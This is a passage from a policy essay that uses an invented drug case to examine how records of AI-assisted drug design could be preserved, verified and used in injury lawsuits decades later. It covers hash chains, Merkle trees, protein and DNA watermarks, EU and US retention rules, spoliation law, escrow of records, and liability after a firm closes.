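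Suppose the 2027 log has 100 records and record 37 gives the drug a cancer-risk score of 0.31. In 2048 an employee changes it to 0.03. Anyone who recomputes h(37) now gets a different value from the stored hash. If the employee replaces h(37) too, h(38) no longer matches, so the employee has to replace all 64 hashes from h(37) to h(100). A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain then passes every internal check.

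The forgery fails only if someone outside the company has a copy of the original h(100). *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what AI agents may do, notes that an insider who rewrites the system's whole log table can be caught only by comparing it with an outside copy. Keeping a log on another of the company's servers does not solve the problem because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, everyone still has to trust the operator.

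A timestamping service can act as the outsider. Under a standard called RFC 3161, the company sends the service a hash of the record, and the service adds the date and time and signs the result without seeing the record itself. The timestamp shows that the record existed by that date, so the company has to request it in 2027. A timestamp from 2048 would do very little to prove that the file was written in 2027.

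Hash chains work poorly when the company wants to prove one record without disclosing the rest, because checking record 37 against h(100) requires every record after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats until one hash, the root, remains. A million records need about 20 rounds, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

To prove that a record is in the tree, the company hands over the record and the neighbouring hash from each round. The checker combines them in order and should get the timestamped root. If the cancer score in the record has changed, the checker gets a different root. The proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and it discloses none of the other records. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 KB of proof. Web browsers already rely on such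 public logs to detect fraudulent website certificates.

These methods weaken slowly over time. SHA-1, a hash function, was published in 1995, and researchers first produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. This weakness lets someone prepare two versions of a file in advance, but it does not make it easy to alter an old file without changing its hash. Signatures are more vulnerable, because anyone who obtained or worked out a timestamping service's secret key could backdate documents. The usual precaution is to have old timestamps stamped again with newer methods before the old methods become unsafe, and someone has to remember to do this for decades.

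### Records that were false or incomplete when written

A hash chain protects whatever the company records, even if it is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a program that runs an AI agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log, then made the program leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another protected log, lists completeness among the properties that log is not designed to guarantee.

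Omitting records is an easier way to mislead a court than falsifying them, because every surviving record is genuine. If the language model flags the drug in 80% of runs, a company that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one run that doesn't flag it (1 − 0.8^10). The company could save only that run, add it to a hash chain and have it timestamped the same afternoon.

Gaps also arise by accident. Dai and colleagues found that a widely used program, SWE-agent, had left out some of the model's requests to use tools in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. The researchers also altered records themselves, and the AI examiner that was best at telling these from genuine ones caught only about half. A panel of people caught 37%. None of the 16 agent programs the team audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

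Comparing the log with a second one, which the program could not write to, worked far better. In one test, this caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In the invented case, the developer's server log could be the second log, and it would show ten requests where the company's file had one.

Suzuki's results favour running an open model on the design company's own machines, where the company can fix the settings and keep the weights. But then no outside developer sees the requests, and the company alone writes the record. It would need a second, independent record, such as an outside firm's log of everything that passes in and out of the model.

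Zhao draws a useful distinction between disproving a claim and proving it. Suppose the design company says that its toxicologist reviewed every cancer warning. One genuine warning with no review disproves this, provided the review records are complete. To prove it, the company needs independent evidence that no warnings existed beyond those reviewed. If a required record is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. A court must still decide for one side, and the burden of proof usually falls on the patient.

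### Existing formats and rules

Several formats already cover parts of the design record. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general standard for describing where data came from. PROV files describe things, activities, and the people, organisations or programs responsible for them. For example, a file could record that a screening run produced candidate 17, that the run used version 4 of a toxicity model, and that a named chemist was in charge. PROV gives firms a common format for joining their files, but it does not list the facts they have to record or protect those facts from editing.

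Electronic laboratory notebooks are closer to what scientists use. They store dated entries, attached data and signatures, often including one from a colleague who has read the page. Until 2013, US patents went to the first person to invent something, so companies had a strong reason to keep notebooks that would stand up in court. In AI-assisted design, these notebooks can be incomplete because scientists decide what to paste in, and may save the chosen molecule but not the 200 others the model proposed.

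The US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, are stricter. They require a time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted a record, with earlier entries still readable. Each signature must show the person's name, the date and what the signature means, such as approval. But Part 11 covers only records that other FDA rules require, and the FDA's rules for laboratory safety studies exclude basic exploratory work. A company can therefore comply fully in 2033 and have no record of why it picked the molecule in 2027.

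European rules leave a similar gap. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drug design, and it exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Zhao objects that even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a given question. Two more detailed logging standards, one international and one European, were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. Suzuki reports that a draft annex to the EU's rules on making medicines would limit AI in critical steps to models that always give the same output for the same input. Its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models.

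Recent designs for AI agent logs come closest to the list at the start of this section. *KYA* (2026) stores the prompts, the model's responses, each tool call with its exact inputs, the messages between agents and the human approvals in a hash chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages and signs a whole agent session, and adds an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle tree. Neither was built for late injury claims, so a company would still have to add the rejected candidates, the laboratory results and the batch numbers. Record-keeping habits would also have to change. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that only five of 69 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's services were fit for reproduction.

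### Evidence in the product itself

If the files are gone, the product itself may still contain evidence of its origin. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each one of 20 types. Many positions can take more than one type without much effect, so a model can leave a watermark in its choices. In a simplified version, a secret key splits the 20 types into two halves at each position, and the model picks from one half slightly more often. An unmarked protein has an amino acid from the favored half at about half its positions. The chance that an unmarked protein of 120 amino acids would have one at 84 or more positions is about one in 140,000.

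*SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's set of watermarks for biology, which are mainly intended to prevent misuse. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that marked proteins bound their targets as well as unmarked ones in laboratory tests on three targets. *生物安全领域里程碑* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the mark can be checked on the physical protein as well as in the computer file. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the method as a proof of concept for companies that make DNA to order and need to know whether a sequence is safe.

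A patient could use a watermark to prove that a certain developer's model was involved if the manufacturer denied it or had lost the file, but the watermark may not show who used the model. *MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival method, points out that SynthID Bio's mark cannot carry a multi-digit code, such as a customer number. *FoldMark* (2024) can embed a 16-bit code in a protein structure, enough to tell 65,536 users apart, and recovers nearly 100% of the bits. But every bit has to be right to identify the user, and at 99% accuracy per bit, the whole code would be right 85% of the time. FoldMark also puts its mark in the predicted atom positions, which identifies a computer file, but it is less clear that the mark would survive in a manufactured protein.

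A company usually adjusts a protein many times between the model's proposal and the final drug, and each change can weaken the mark. The review *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* raises this problem and notes that many design tools are open source, so users can choose one that adds no mark. MARCO's mark passes into the outputs of other models trained on marked structures, which helps a developer detect copying but could lead a court to identify the wrong developer as the source of a design.

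DNA can also carry a hidden mark, because several three-letter codes can stand for the same amino acid. The method in *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) swaps such codes to mark a gene without changing the protein it makes. The protein doesn't carry the mark, so an investigator would need the manufacturer's stored cells to find it. With a gene therapy like Skysona, the investigator could look in the patient's own cells, which still contain the inserted DNA.

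Researchers can also guess who designed a piece of DNA from the designer's habits, even without a deliberate mark. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a model on 42,364 DNA sequences that 2,230 laboratories deposited in a public collection. The model identified the right laboratory 48% of the time, and the right laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, raised these figures to 76% and 85%.

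A 76% chance would meet the civil standard of proof, but only if the true designer is in the collection. If there is an even chance of that, the figure falls to 38%. Drug companies don't routinely deposit their DNA there, and designers who use the same AI model may have fewer personal habits to detect. Physical evidence can also be inconclusive. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* reports that the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters took nearly a decade and cost $100 million, and that the US National Academy of Sciences still concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

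Small molecules, which include most pills, have almost no room for a mark. A typical one has 20 to 40 atoms besides hydrogen, and replacing any of them can change how the drug binds, dissolves or breaks down in the liver. Even if a chemist found three places where either of two options worked equally well, there would be only eight possible versions, so an unmarked molecule would match the marked version by chance one time in eight. Two teams can also reach the same structure by different routes. Isotopes and impurities in a pill may help to show which factory made it, but they can't show who designed it or whether a model was involved. In the invented case, evidence of how the pill was designed would have to come from files.

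### What it costs to store

The text takes little storage. A drug project that runs 10,000 agent sessions of 200,000 tokens each produces 2 billion tokens, or 8 GB at 4 bytes per token. The company should also store the sessions as plain English text, which takes about the same space, because token numbers are unreadable without the model's dictionary. Hashes for a million records add about 32 MB.

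A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, or 125 times as much as the sessions. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the sessions costs about $2 a year and storing the weights $240. From the design in 2027 to the EU deadline in 2058, one copy of the sessions would cost roughly $60 and one copy of the weights $7,400. The developer needs to store the weights only once for all its customers. A specialised toxicity model may be thousands of times smaller, and a design company that runs one on its own computers can keep a copy.

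These sums leave out the larger expenses. Raw data from laboratory instruments can take up far more space than the text. Someone also has to renew the timestamps, move the files to new storage as the old storage fails, and keep track of which file belongs to which drug after companies merge. Running a trillion-parameter model again in 2050 would require engineers who can make 2027 software work on the computers of that time.

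## How long records are kept, and how long they would be needed

Under most current rules, every firm in the invented case could delete its 2027 files before the diagnosis in 2049, so the design records might no longer exist when they are needed in 2050.

### What AI developers have to keep

Prompts and outputs are usually the first records to disappear. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect API abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if a law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

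Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data storage if they want to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Google's policy for its Gemini programming interface set the period at 55 days in 2025. These periods may be long enough to catch a hacker, but a drug takes years to reach its first patient, so records of its design could be deleted long before any harm appears.

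The main legal duties cover other kinds of record. The table applies them to a model that a developer released and a design company used in 2027.

| Record | Minimum period | Could be deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system (EU AI Act) | Six months | 2028 |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system (EU AI Act) | 10 years from release | 2037 |
| Old versions of a general-purpose model's documentation (EU code) | 10 years from release | 2037 |
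| Risk-management records for the most powerful models (EU code) | 10 years | About 2037 |
| Reports of serious incidents (EU code) | 5 years | 5 years after the report |
| Unredacted safety documents (California and New York) | 5 years | About 2032 |

The first two rows come from Articles 18, 19 and 26 of the AI Act, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. The system's provider and the business that uses it must each keep the logs under its control. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

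The EU code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets a ten-year period for keeping documentation, starting when the developer puts the model on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) started the period when the developer withdrew the model. For a model on the market from 2027 to 2031, the period would have ended in 2041 under the draft, four years later than under the final text. The code's safety chapter sets the periods for incident reports and risk-management records, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

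New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act. The original version required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is closer to California's SB 53. The amended version requires developers that black out parts of a published document to keep the full text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

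The two state laws also address a different danger. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping control. This definition would not cover a drug that slowly gave cancer to 5,000 people.

### Are specialist design models covered at all?

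Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general chatbot that chemists use does not qualify for the exclusion. A toxicity model that drug companies use only to screen candidates might, but the Act doesn't define scientific research, and it is unclear whether the term covers commercial drug discovery. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, has argued that it does.

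Even if the Act covers the toxicity model, drug design is not on its list of high-risk uses, so neither the six-month nor the ten-year retention period would apply. Control software inside an implant could be high-risk, but its logs would show how the implant behaved, not how it was designed.

The duties for general-purpose models probably don't cover specialist models either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model for weather or physical systems falls outside the definition even with ten times that much training. A model that produces only protein structures or toxicity scores should fall outside for the same reason.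 California and New York also limit their laws to models with general abilities that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

GPT-Rosalind, as a language model, would probably meet the Commission's test, so the EU code's ten-year retention period could apply to it. But the documents it covers describe the model and its training, and would not include what the design company asked in 2027 or what the model answered.

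Specialist models are therefore mostly free of retention duties, although their predictions would be the easiest for an investigator to reproduce from stored weights. The guidelines don't affect liability law, so the developer of a specialist model could still be sued over it.

### What drug and chemical rules require

Laboratories and factories have kept records under legal rules for much longer. The table assumes that the drug's trials ended in 2032, regulators approved it in 2033, the patient's box expired in 2035 and sales stopped in 2043.

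| Record | Period | Could be deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| US production records for a batch | 1 year after the batch expires | 2036 |
| US clinical trial records | 2 years after approval | 2035 |
| US animal and laboratory safety studies | The shortest of several periods, here 2 years after approval | 2035 |
| EU clinical trial master file | 25 years after the trial ends | 2057 |
| EU registration data on industrial chemicals | 10 years after the last supply | 2053 |
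| US records of workers' exposure to toxic substances | 30 years | 2063 for a 2033 record |
| EU list of workers exposed to carcinogens | 40 years after exposure ends | 2083 for a worker exposed until 2043 |

The patient suing in 2050 would find the European trial file, if the company ran trials in Europe. US rules would have let the company discard its animal studies from 2035. Companies often keep such records longer than required, but the patient can't be sure they will.

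The periods differ because the rules have different purposes. The FDA requires records so that its inspectors can check an application and a factory, which they can do within a few years. The two rules on workers require records to be kept for decades because occupational diseases appear late. Gene therapy is a partial exception among medicines. The FDA recommends that companies follow patients for up to 15 years if the treatment inserts itself into their DNA, and EU law requires the seller to keep data tracing each gene or cell therapy from its source to the patient until 30 years after the product's expiry date.

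None of these periods covers the exploratory work of 2027, when the design company chose the molecule.

### How long the records would be needed

The time for which a design record could matter is the sum of four periods:

years from design to first sale + years on sale + repose period + time to disclosure

For the invented drug, with ten years on sale and the EU's 25-year limit for latent injuries, this gives 6 + 10 + 25 + 2 = 43 years. Someone who took one of the last pills in 2043 could sue until 2068, and the design company would need to keep its 2027 files until about 2070.

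The final two years allow time for the claimant to identify the other firms involved. Filing the claim obliges the manufacturer to preserve its records, but the claimant may not learn that a model developer was involved until they see the manufacturer's files, and the developer could delete its logs in the meantime.

The number of years on sale makes the most difference. US companies sold DES for use in pregnancy for about 30 years, and records for a drug sold that long would be needed for 63 years. With a ten-year repose period and no exception for latent disease, records for the drug sold for ten years would be needed for 28 years. Records for an industrial chemical that goes on sale one year after its design would be needed for 38 years. Where the law sets no outer limit, as with negligence claims in England, the calculation gives no end date.

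A claim that the AI model itself was defective would expire in 2052. But if the developer deleted all its records in 2054, it would destroy evidence that patients could use against the design company and the manufacturer until 2070.

### What old files have revealed

In 1935 a trade magazine asked the US asbestos industry about publishing an article on asbestosis, the lung scarring that the dust causes. Sumner Simpson, the president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed. A claimant's lawyer obtained the letters 42 years later, in 1977. Asbestos companies had been arguing that nobody knew of the danger to their customers' workers until the 1960s. The letters helped claimants show that executives had known of the disease much earlier and had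 preferred to keep it quiet.

Old DuPont documents led to compensation and to a study to prove general causation, which might not have happened without them. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, sued the company. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages about C8, a PFAS chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. Some were about 50 years old. They showed that company researchers had found liver effects in animals by 1961 and that DuPont had detected C8 in local drinking water in 1984. Residents then brought a class action. Its settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people, and by 2012 a panel of scientists had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

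These papers survived largely because they sat in storage and nobody threw them away. Logs can't survive that way on a server that deletes them after 30 days.

More than 30,000 people in Britain caught HIV or hepatitis C from blood and blood products that the National Health Service gave them, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Many found that their medical records were missing. Staff at the Department of Health had also destroyed files of the committee that advised on blood safety, covering the period when it discussed screening donors for hepatitis C. An internal audit in 2000 attributed the destruction to an inexperienced employee, but the Infected Blood Inquiry's 2024 report concluded that it was deliberate. By then, the uncertainty had lasted about three decades, and the inquiry had to reconstruct decisions from copies in other archives and the memories of elderly witnesses.

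Paper records from the 1930s also had an advantage in US courts that a 2027 file will lack. Courts normally exclude written statements by people who do not testify, but they made an exception for documents at least 20 years old. In Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries (1991), a federal appeals court relied on the special treatment of old documents when it held that a jury should have seen the Simpson letters. In 2017 the judiciary limited the exception to documents written before 1998, partly because it feared a flood of unreliable electronic files. The patient could still use the design company's own statements against it. To use the developer's log against the design company, the patient would probably need someone to certify how the developer kept its records in 2027.

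### Why the duty to preserve evidence starts too late

US law punishes the destruction of evidence (spoliation), but the duty to preserve evidence generally arises only when a lawsuit has begun or is reasonably foreseeable. Federal Rule 37(e) applies the same principle to lost electronic files. If a party should have preserved a file for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and cannot replace it, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell the jury to assume that the file was unfavourable only if the party deleted it to keep it from the other side.

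In 2027 nobody has taken the drug, so the design company can't foresee a lawsuit by a particular patient. It could probably delete its files on an ordinary schedule until reports of cancer began to arrive. If the first worrying study appeared in 2040, the manufacturer would have to stop deleting relevant files that year, but the developer's 30-day log would have been gone for 13 years.

Following a deletion schedule does not always protect a company. In Lewy v. Remington Arms (1988), a rifle maker had discarded customer complaints after three years, as its policy allowed. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether three years was reasonable for such documents and whether the company should have known that they would matter later. The patient could argue that safety predictions for a drug sold to thousands of people are the same kind of document. But the Remington files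 were on paper, and under the 2015 version of Rule 37(e), courts cannot impose the harshest penalties for merely careless deletion of electronic files.

A company takes a bigger risk if it designs its retention schedule around a lawsuit it already expects. The chip designer Rambus held "shred days" while it prepared to sue competitors over its patents, and in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of spoliation, the destruction of evidence a party has a duty to preserve. Firms outside a lawsuit usually have no duty to preserve anything until they receive a legal demand, and the developer will probably be in that position for most of the drug's life.

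### Whether deletion escapes the European presumption

The European Union has a stronger disclosure rule for product claims. Under Article 9 of its 2024 product liability directive, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can obtain relevant evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

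On the ordinary meaning of the words, a file that the company deleted in 2035 is not at its disposal in 2050, so the company would not have failed to disclose anything under Article 9 and the presumption would not apply. The directive contains no duty to create or keep design records, so a company that lawfully deleted a damaging file could be better off than one that kept it.

The claimant could argue that a court should interpret the presumption in light of its purpose, which is to stop defendants from benefiting when they withhold evidence. This argument is strong if the company deleted the file after it heard of the first cancers, but weak if the company deleted it years earlier on a routine schedule. The claimant could also rely on some national laws. German courts, for example, can draw conclusions against a party that culpably destroyed evidence, but the claimant has to show that the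 party was at fault.

Article 10(4), which helps claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof, may be the most useful of the three. It covers difficulties due "in particular" to technical or scientific complexity, which suggests that other difficulties, such as missing files, can also count. But the claimant still has to show that a defect was likely, and the missing file might have been the best evidence of that. No court has yet ruled on any of these arguments.

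If the design company holds the design record but the manufacturer's contract allows the manufacturer to demand it, a court might well treat the record as being at the manufacturer's disposal. If the contract gives no such right, the patient would probably have to sue the design company as well to get the record. A manufacturer that wants to disclose as little as possible would then have a reason not to ask for the right.

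### Reasons to delete

Companies learned from the asbestos and C8 cases that old files can cost them money in court. A lawyer advising the design company in 2035 would see little benefit in keeping a list of 200 rejected candidates, some with better toxicity scores than the drug on sale.

Customers may also want their records deleted to protect trade secrets. An unpatented molecule can lose much of its value if a competitor sees it, so a drug company may choose an AI service that stores nothing. OpenAI is now trying to make zero retention compatible with its strongest models. According to Axios, the company is testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. If the system works, developers will lose one of their main reasons to store customers' requests even for 30 days.

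Secrecy is a weaker objection when the design company itself stores the records, because it already knows the molecule. It is also a weak objection to disclosure in a European court, because Article 9 requires judges to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and allows them to order measures to keep trade secrets confidential.

Data-protection law covers only the parts of the design record that relate to identifiable people. A molecule is not personal data, but the name of the chemist who approved it is, and a health record in a training set may be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The regulation allows storage that another law requires, and it limits the right to erasure where someone needs the data for a legal claim. It is unclear whether a design company could lawfully keep names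 for 43 years in case of an unknown future lawsuit. A law that set the retention period would largely solve this problem. Meanwhile, the company could replace each name with a code and store the key separately.

The 2025 dispute over ChatGPT logs showed how strongly people object when a court stops a company from deleting records. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that it was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI called the order a threat to its users' privacy and appealed, but the district judge upheld it in June. After the parties reached an agreement, the obligation to save new logs ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

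The order would have done little for someone in the patient's position, because it came after a lawsuit had started and could not restore logs that OpenAI had already deleted. It also did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements, which probably include the companies with the most valuable molecules. The privacy objection to the order was much stronger than it would be for design records, because millions of people had typed private matters into ChatGPT. A narrow duty to keep records, limited to companies that develop products, would not cover those conversations.

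### Reasons to keep

Patents give a design company a reason to keep some of its records for about 26 years. US law doesn't recognise an AI system as an inventor, so the company may have to prove that a person made the necessary contribution. If it applies for a patent in 2028, the patent normally expires in 2048, and the company can sue for the last infringements until 2054. But the files that prove invention concern the chosen molecule and the people who worked on it, and need not include the warnings, the rejected candidates or the cancelled tests.

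The record can also help a company defend itself, for example by showing how many false alarms surrounded a warning that it ignored. But the company learns whether the record helps or hurts its case before it decides whether to keep it. If careful companies keep their records and careless ones don't, claimants will have the least evidence in cases against careless companies, where they need it most.

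### Starting the clock when the product is sold

Lawmakers could measure the retention period from the product's last sale. EU chemicals law already does this, and EU manufacturing rules require drug companies to keep the critical data behind an approval for as long as the approval remains in force. Design records would have to be kept for 27 years after the last sale, 25 to cover the repose period and two for disclosure. For the invented drug, last sold in 2043, that means until 2070.

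On its own, such a rule would start too late, because the developer's logs from 2027 would be gone by the time the drug first goes on sale in 2033. The law would also need a provisional period, perhaps 15 years from the design, during which firms keep the file of every project. If a product reached the market in that time, the longer period would apply. If not, the firm could delete the file. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and many candidates never reach trials, so most files would not need to be kept beyond the provisional period.

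The developer doesn't know which of its customers' requests led to a drug. The manufacturer would have to notify the design company of the first sale, and the design company would have to pass the notice to the developer with a project number. The notice could fail at either step, particularly after a merger.

A zero-retention service could give the evidence to its customer instead of storing it. For each exchange, the developer would sign a numbered receipt containing hashes of the prompt and the reply, and send it to the design company. If the file in 2050 contained receipts 1 to 6 and 8 to 10, an investigator would know that one was missing. The receipts would therefore help expose selective editing, but the design company could still lose or delete all of them.

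The main objection is that people write less down when they expect a lawyer to read it. The California Supreme Court majority in the Gilead case feared a similar effect on research into backup drugs. Chemists might discuss a worrying prediction by telephone and leave no note. Automatic logs of prompts and outputs are less vulnerable to this because the software writes them regardless of what the chemist wants, but nothing can force people to record their reasons honestly.

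### Storing the file with a third party

Escrow would put the file out of its owner's control. Some software suppliers already deposit their source code with a neutral firm, which releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt. Patent law has a closer precedent in the Budapest Treaty of 1977, which lets an inventor deposit a microorganism with a recognised collection. The collection must store it for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. Keeping an encrypted file that long should be feasible if collections can do the same with living cells.

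In a design escrow, the company would encrypt its record and deposit it with an escrow firm. It could split the key into three parts, held by the company, the escrow firm and a public body such as a court, any two of which would open the file. The escrow firm could not read the designs on its own, and the company could not delete the deposited copy. A court would probably consider the record to be at the company's disposal, because the company could help to open it. If so, refusing to help would trigger the presumption of a defect under Article 10(2)(a), which the company might have avoided by deleting the record.

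The costs are modest if someone pays at the start. A fund of about $20,000 earning 4% interest would cover a fee of $1,000 a year for 43 years. The risks are harder to estimate. A store of thousands of unpublished molecules, some of them rejected because they were toxic, would attract thieves, and encryption from 2027 might be breakable by 2070. Escrow firms can also fail, so the deposit agreement would have to name a successor.

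Few companies would voluntarily accept an arrangement that mostly helps the people who might sue them. Insurers could require it as a condition of cover, since they also need to know what happened in 2027, and large manufacturers could require it of small design companies. If neither did, legislation would be needed.

### When a firm closes

Several laws already cover what happens to records when a business closes. Under EU chemicals law, whoever winds up the company takes over its duty to keep the information. If the seller of a gene or cell therapy goes bankrupt and nobody takes over the approval, the product's tracing data goes to the European Medicines Agency. An employer that closes must make its carcinogen records available to the responsible authority. The AI Act leaves each member state to decide how a bankrupt provider's documentation for a high-risk system will remain available,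 and requires this only for the rest of the ten-year retention period.

The United States has moved in the other direction. Until 2011, some employers that closed without a successor had to send workers' exposure and medical records to a federal research institute. The safety regulator removed that requirement, and under the current general rule a closing employer only has to tell its workers, three months before closing, that they have a right to see the records.

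US bankruptcy law has a procedure for patient records when a hospital or clinic fails. If there is no money to store them, the bankruptcy trustee publishes a notice, contacts the patients it can reach and gives patients a year to collect their records. It then offers the unclaimed records to federal agencies before destroying them. There is no equivalent procedure for design records. A trustee for the design company could sell them with its patents or abandon them as worthless, and in 2035 no patient would yet know to ask for them.

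## Who pays when the responsible firm no longer exists

Suppose a court awards the patient in the invented case $1 million against the design company in 2050, but the company closed in 2035. The patient can collect only if the company left some money behind, an old insurance policy still covers the claim, or a compensation fund pays.

### After a company closes

Many US start-ups incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years so that it can finish lawsuits, pay its debts and give what remains to its shareholders. It must set money aside for unknown claims only if the facts it already knows make them likely to surface within ten years.

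For a company that dissolves in 2035, the three-year period ends in 2038 and the ten-year period in 2045, four years before the diagnosis. Unless its files already indicate a cancer risk, the company can lawfully distribute all its remaining assets to shareholders. Shareholders never have to return more than they received, and if the company used an optional court-supervised procedure, they owe nothing on claims filed after the three-year period. According to the law journal article *The Integrity of Delaware's Corporate Dissolution Statute*, this lets opportunistic firms avoid paying for products that cause harm years later.

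A claimant may still be able to sue the dissolved company itself. Krafft-Murphy, a plastering firm that had installed sprayed asbestos, dissolved in 1999 without setting anything aside, and its only remaining assets were liability insurance policies. From 2010 it asked courts to dismiss claims filed more than ten years after it dissolved. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *In the Matter of Krafft-Murphy Company, Inc* (2013) that Delaware sets no general deadline for such claims. Unused insurance counts as property, so a judge can appoint a receiver at any time to defend the lawsuits. Illinois bars claims filed more than five years after dissolution.

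Another firm may have bought the design company. After a merger, the surviving firm takes on the liabilities of both. A firm that buys only the assets, such as patents and files, usually doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. US courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the sale was in effect a merger, if the buyer is really the old company continued, or if the parties meant to cheat creditors.

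California added another exception in Ray v. Alad (1977), after a man fell from a ladder whose maker had dissolved. The company that bought the business had kept the factory, staff and name and was making the same ladders, so the court held it liable for the ladder its predecessor had made. Most states have not followed. The exception would not help much against a firm that bought the design company's software and hired its chemists, because neither company sold the pill.

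Bankruptcy can also end a claim before the disease appears. In the Grossman's case (2010), a woman bought asbestos products in 1977 from a retailer that went bankrupt in 1997, and she fell ill about nine years after the bankruptcy. A federal appeals court held that her claim arose when she was exposed, so the bankruptcy could have wiped it out. The court told the lower court to consider whether she had received fair notice. A patient who took the pill in 2033 could face the same argument if the firm went bankrupt in 2035.

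### Why a firm with little money takes less care

Economists call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a firm with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The firm may therefore take risks that are not worth taking and spend too little on safety.

The earlier drug has a 3% chance of causing 30 cancers, or $30 million of harm, and the laboratory test would prevent half of the expected loss. The table shows what the test is worth to the company that has to pay for it.

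| Company's position | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|
| It can pay all $30 million, and would pay immediately | $450,000 |
| It has only $5 million | $75,000 |
| It has $5 million and would pay in 2050, at 4% interest | About $30,000 |
| It also has an even chance of closing before 2050 | About $15,000 |

If the test cost $20,000, a company in the last position would save money by skipping it.

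The table assumes strict liability. Shavell found that negligence gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Under negligence, the test would remove all of the company's expected payment instead of half, and the test's value in the last row would double to about $30,000. The company would run the test if it believed that a court in 2050 could find out whether it had.

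Poor firms also have little reason to insure. A fair premium for $30 million of cover would be 3%, or $900,000. Five-sixths of that would pay for losses the company would never have to bear, because they exceed its own $5 million.

### Which insurance policy pays

An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, no matter when the victim files a claim. A claims-made policy covers claims filed during the policy year, usually only if the injury happened after a date stated in the policy.

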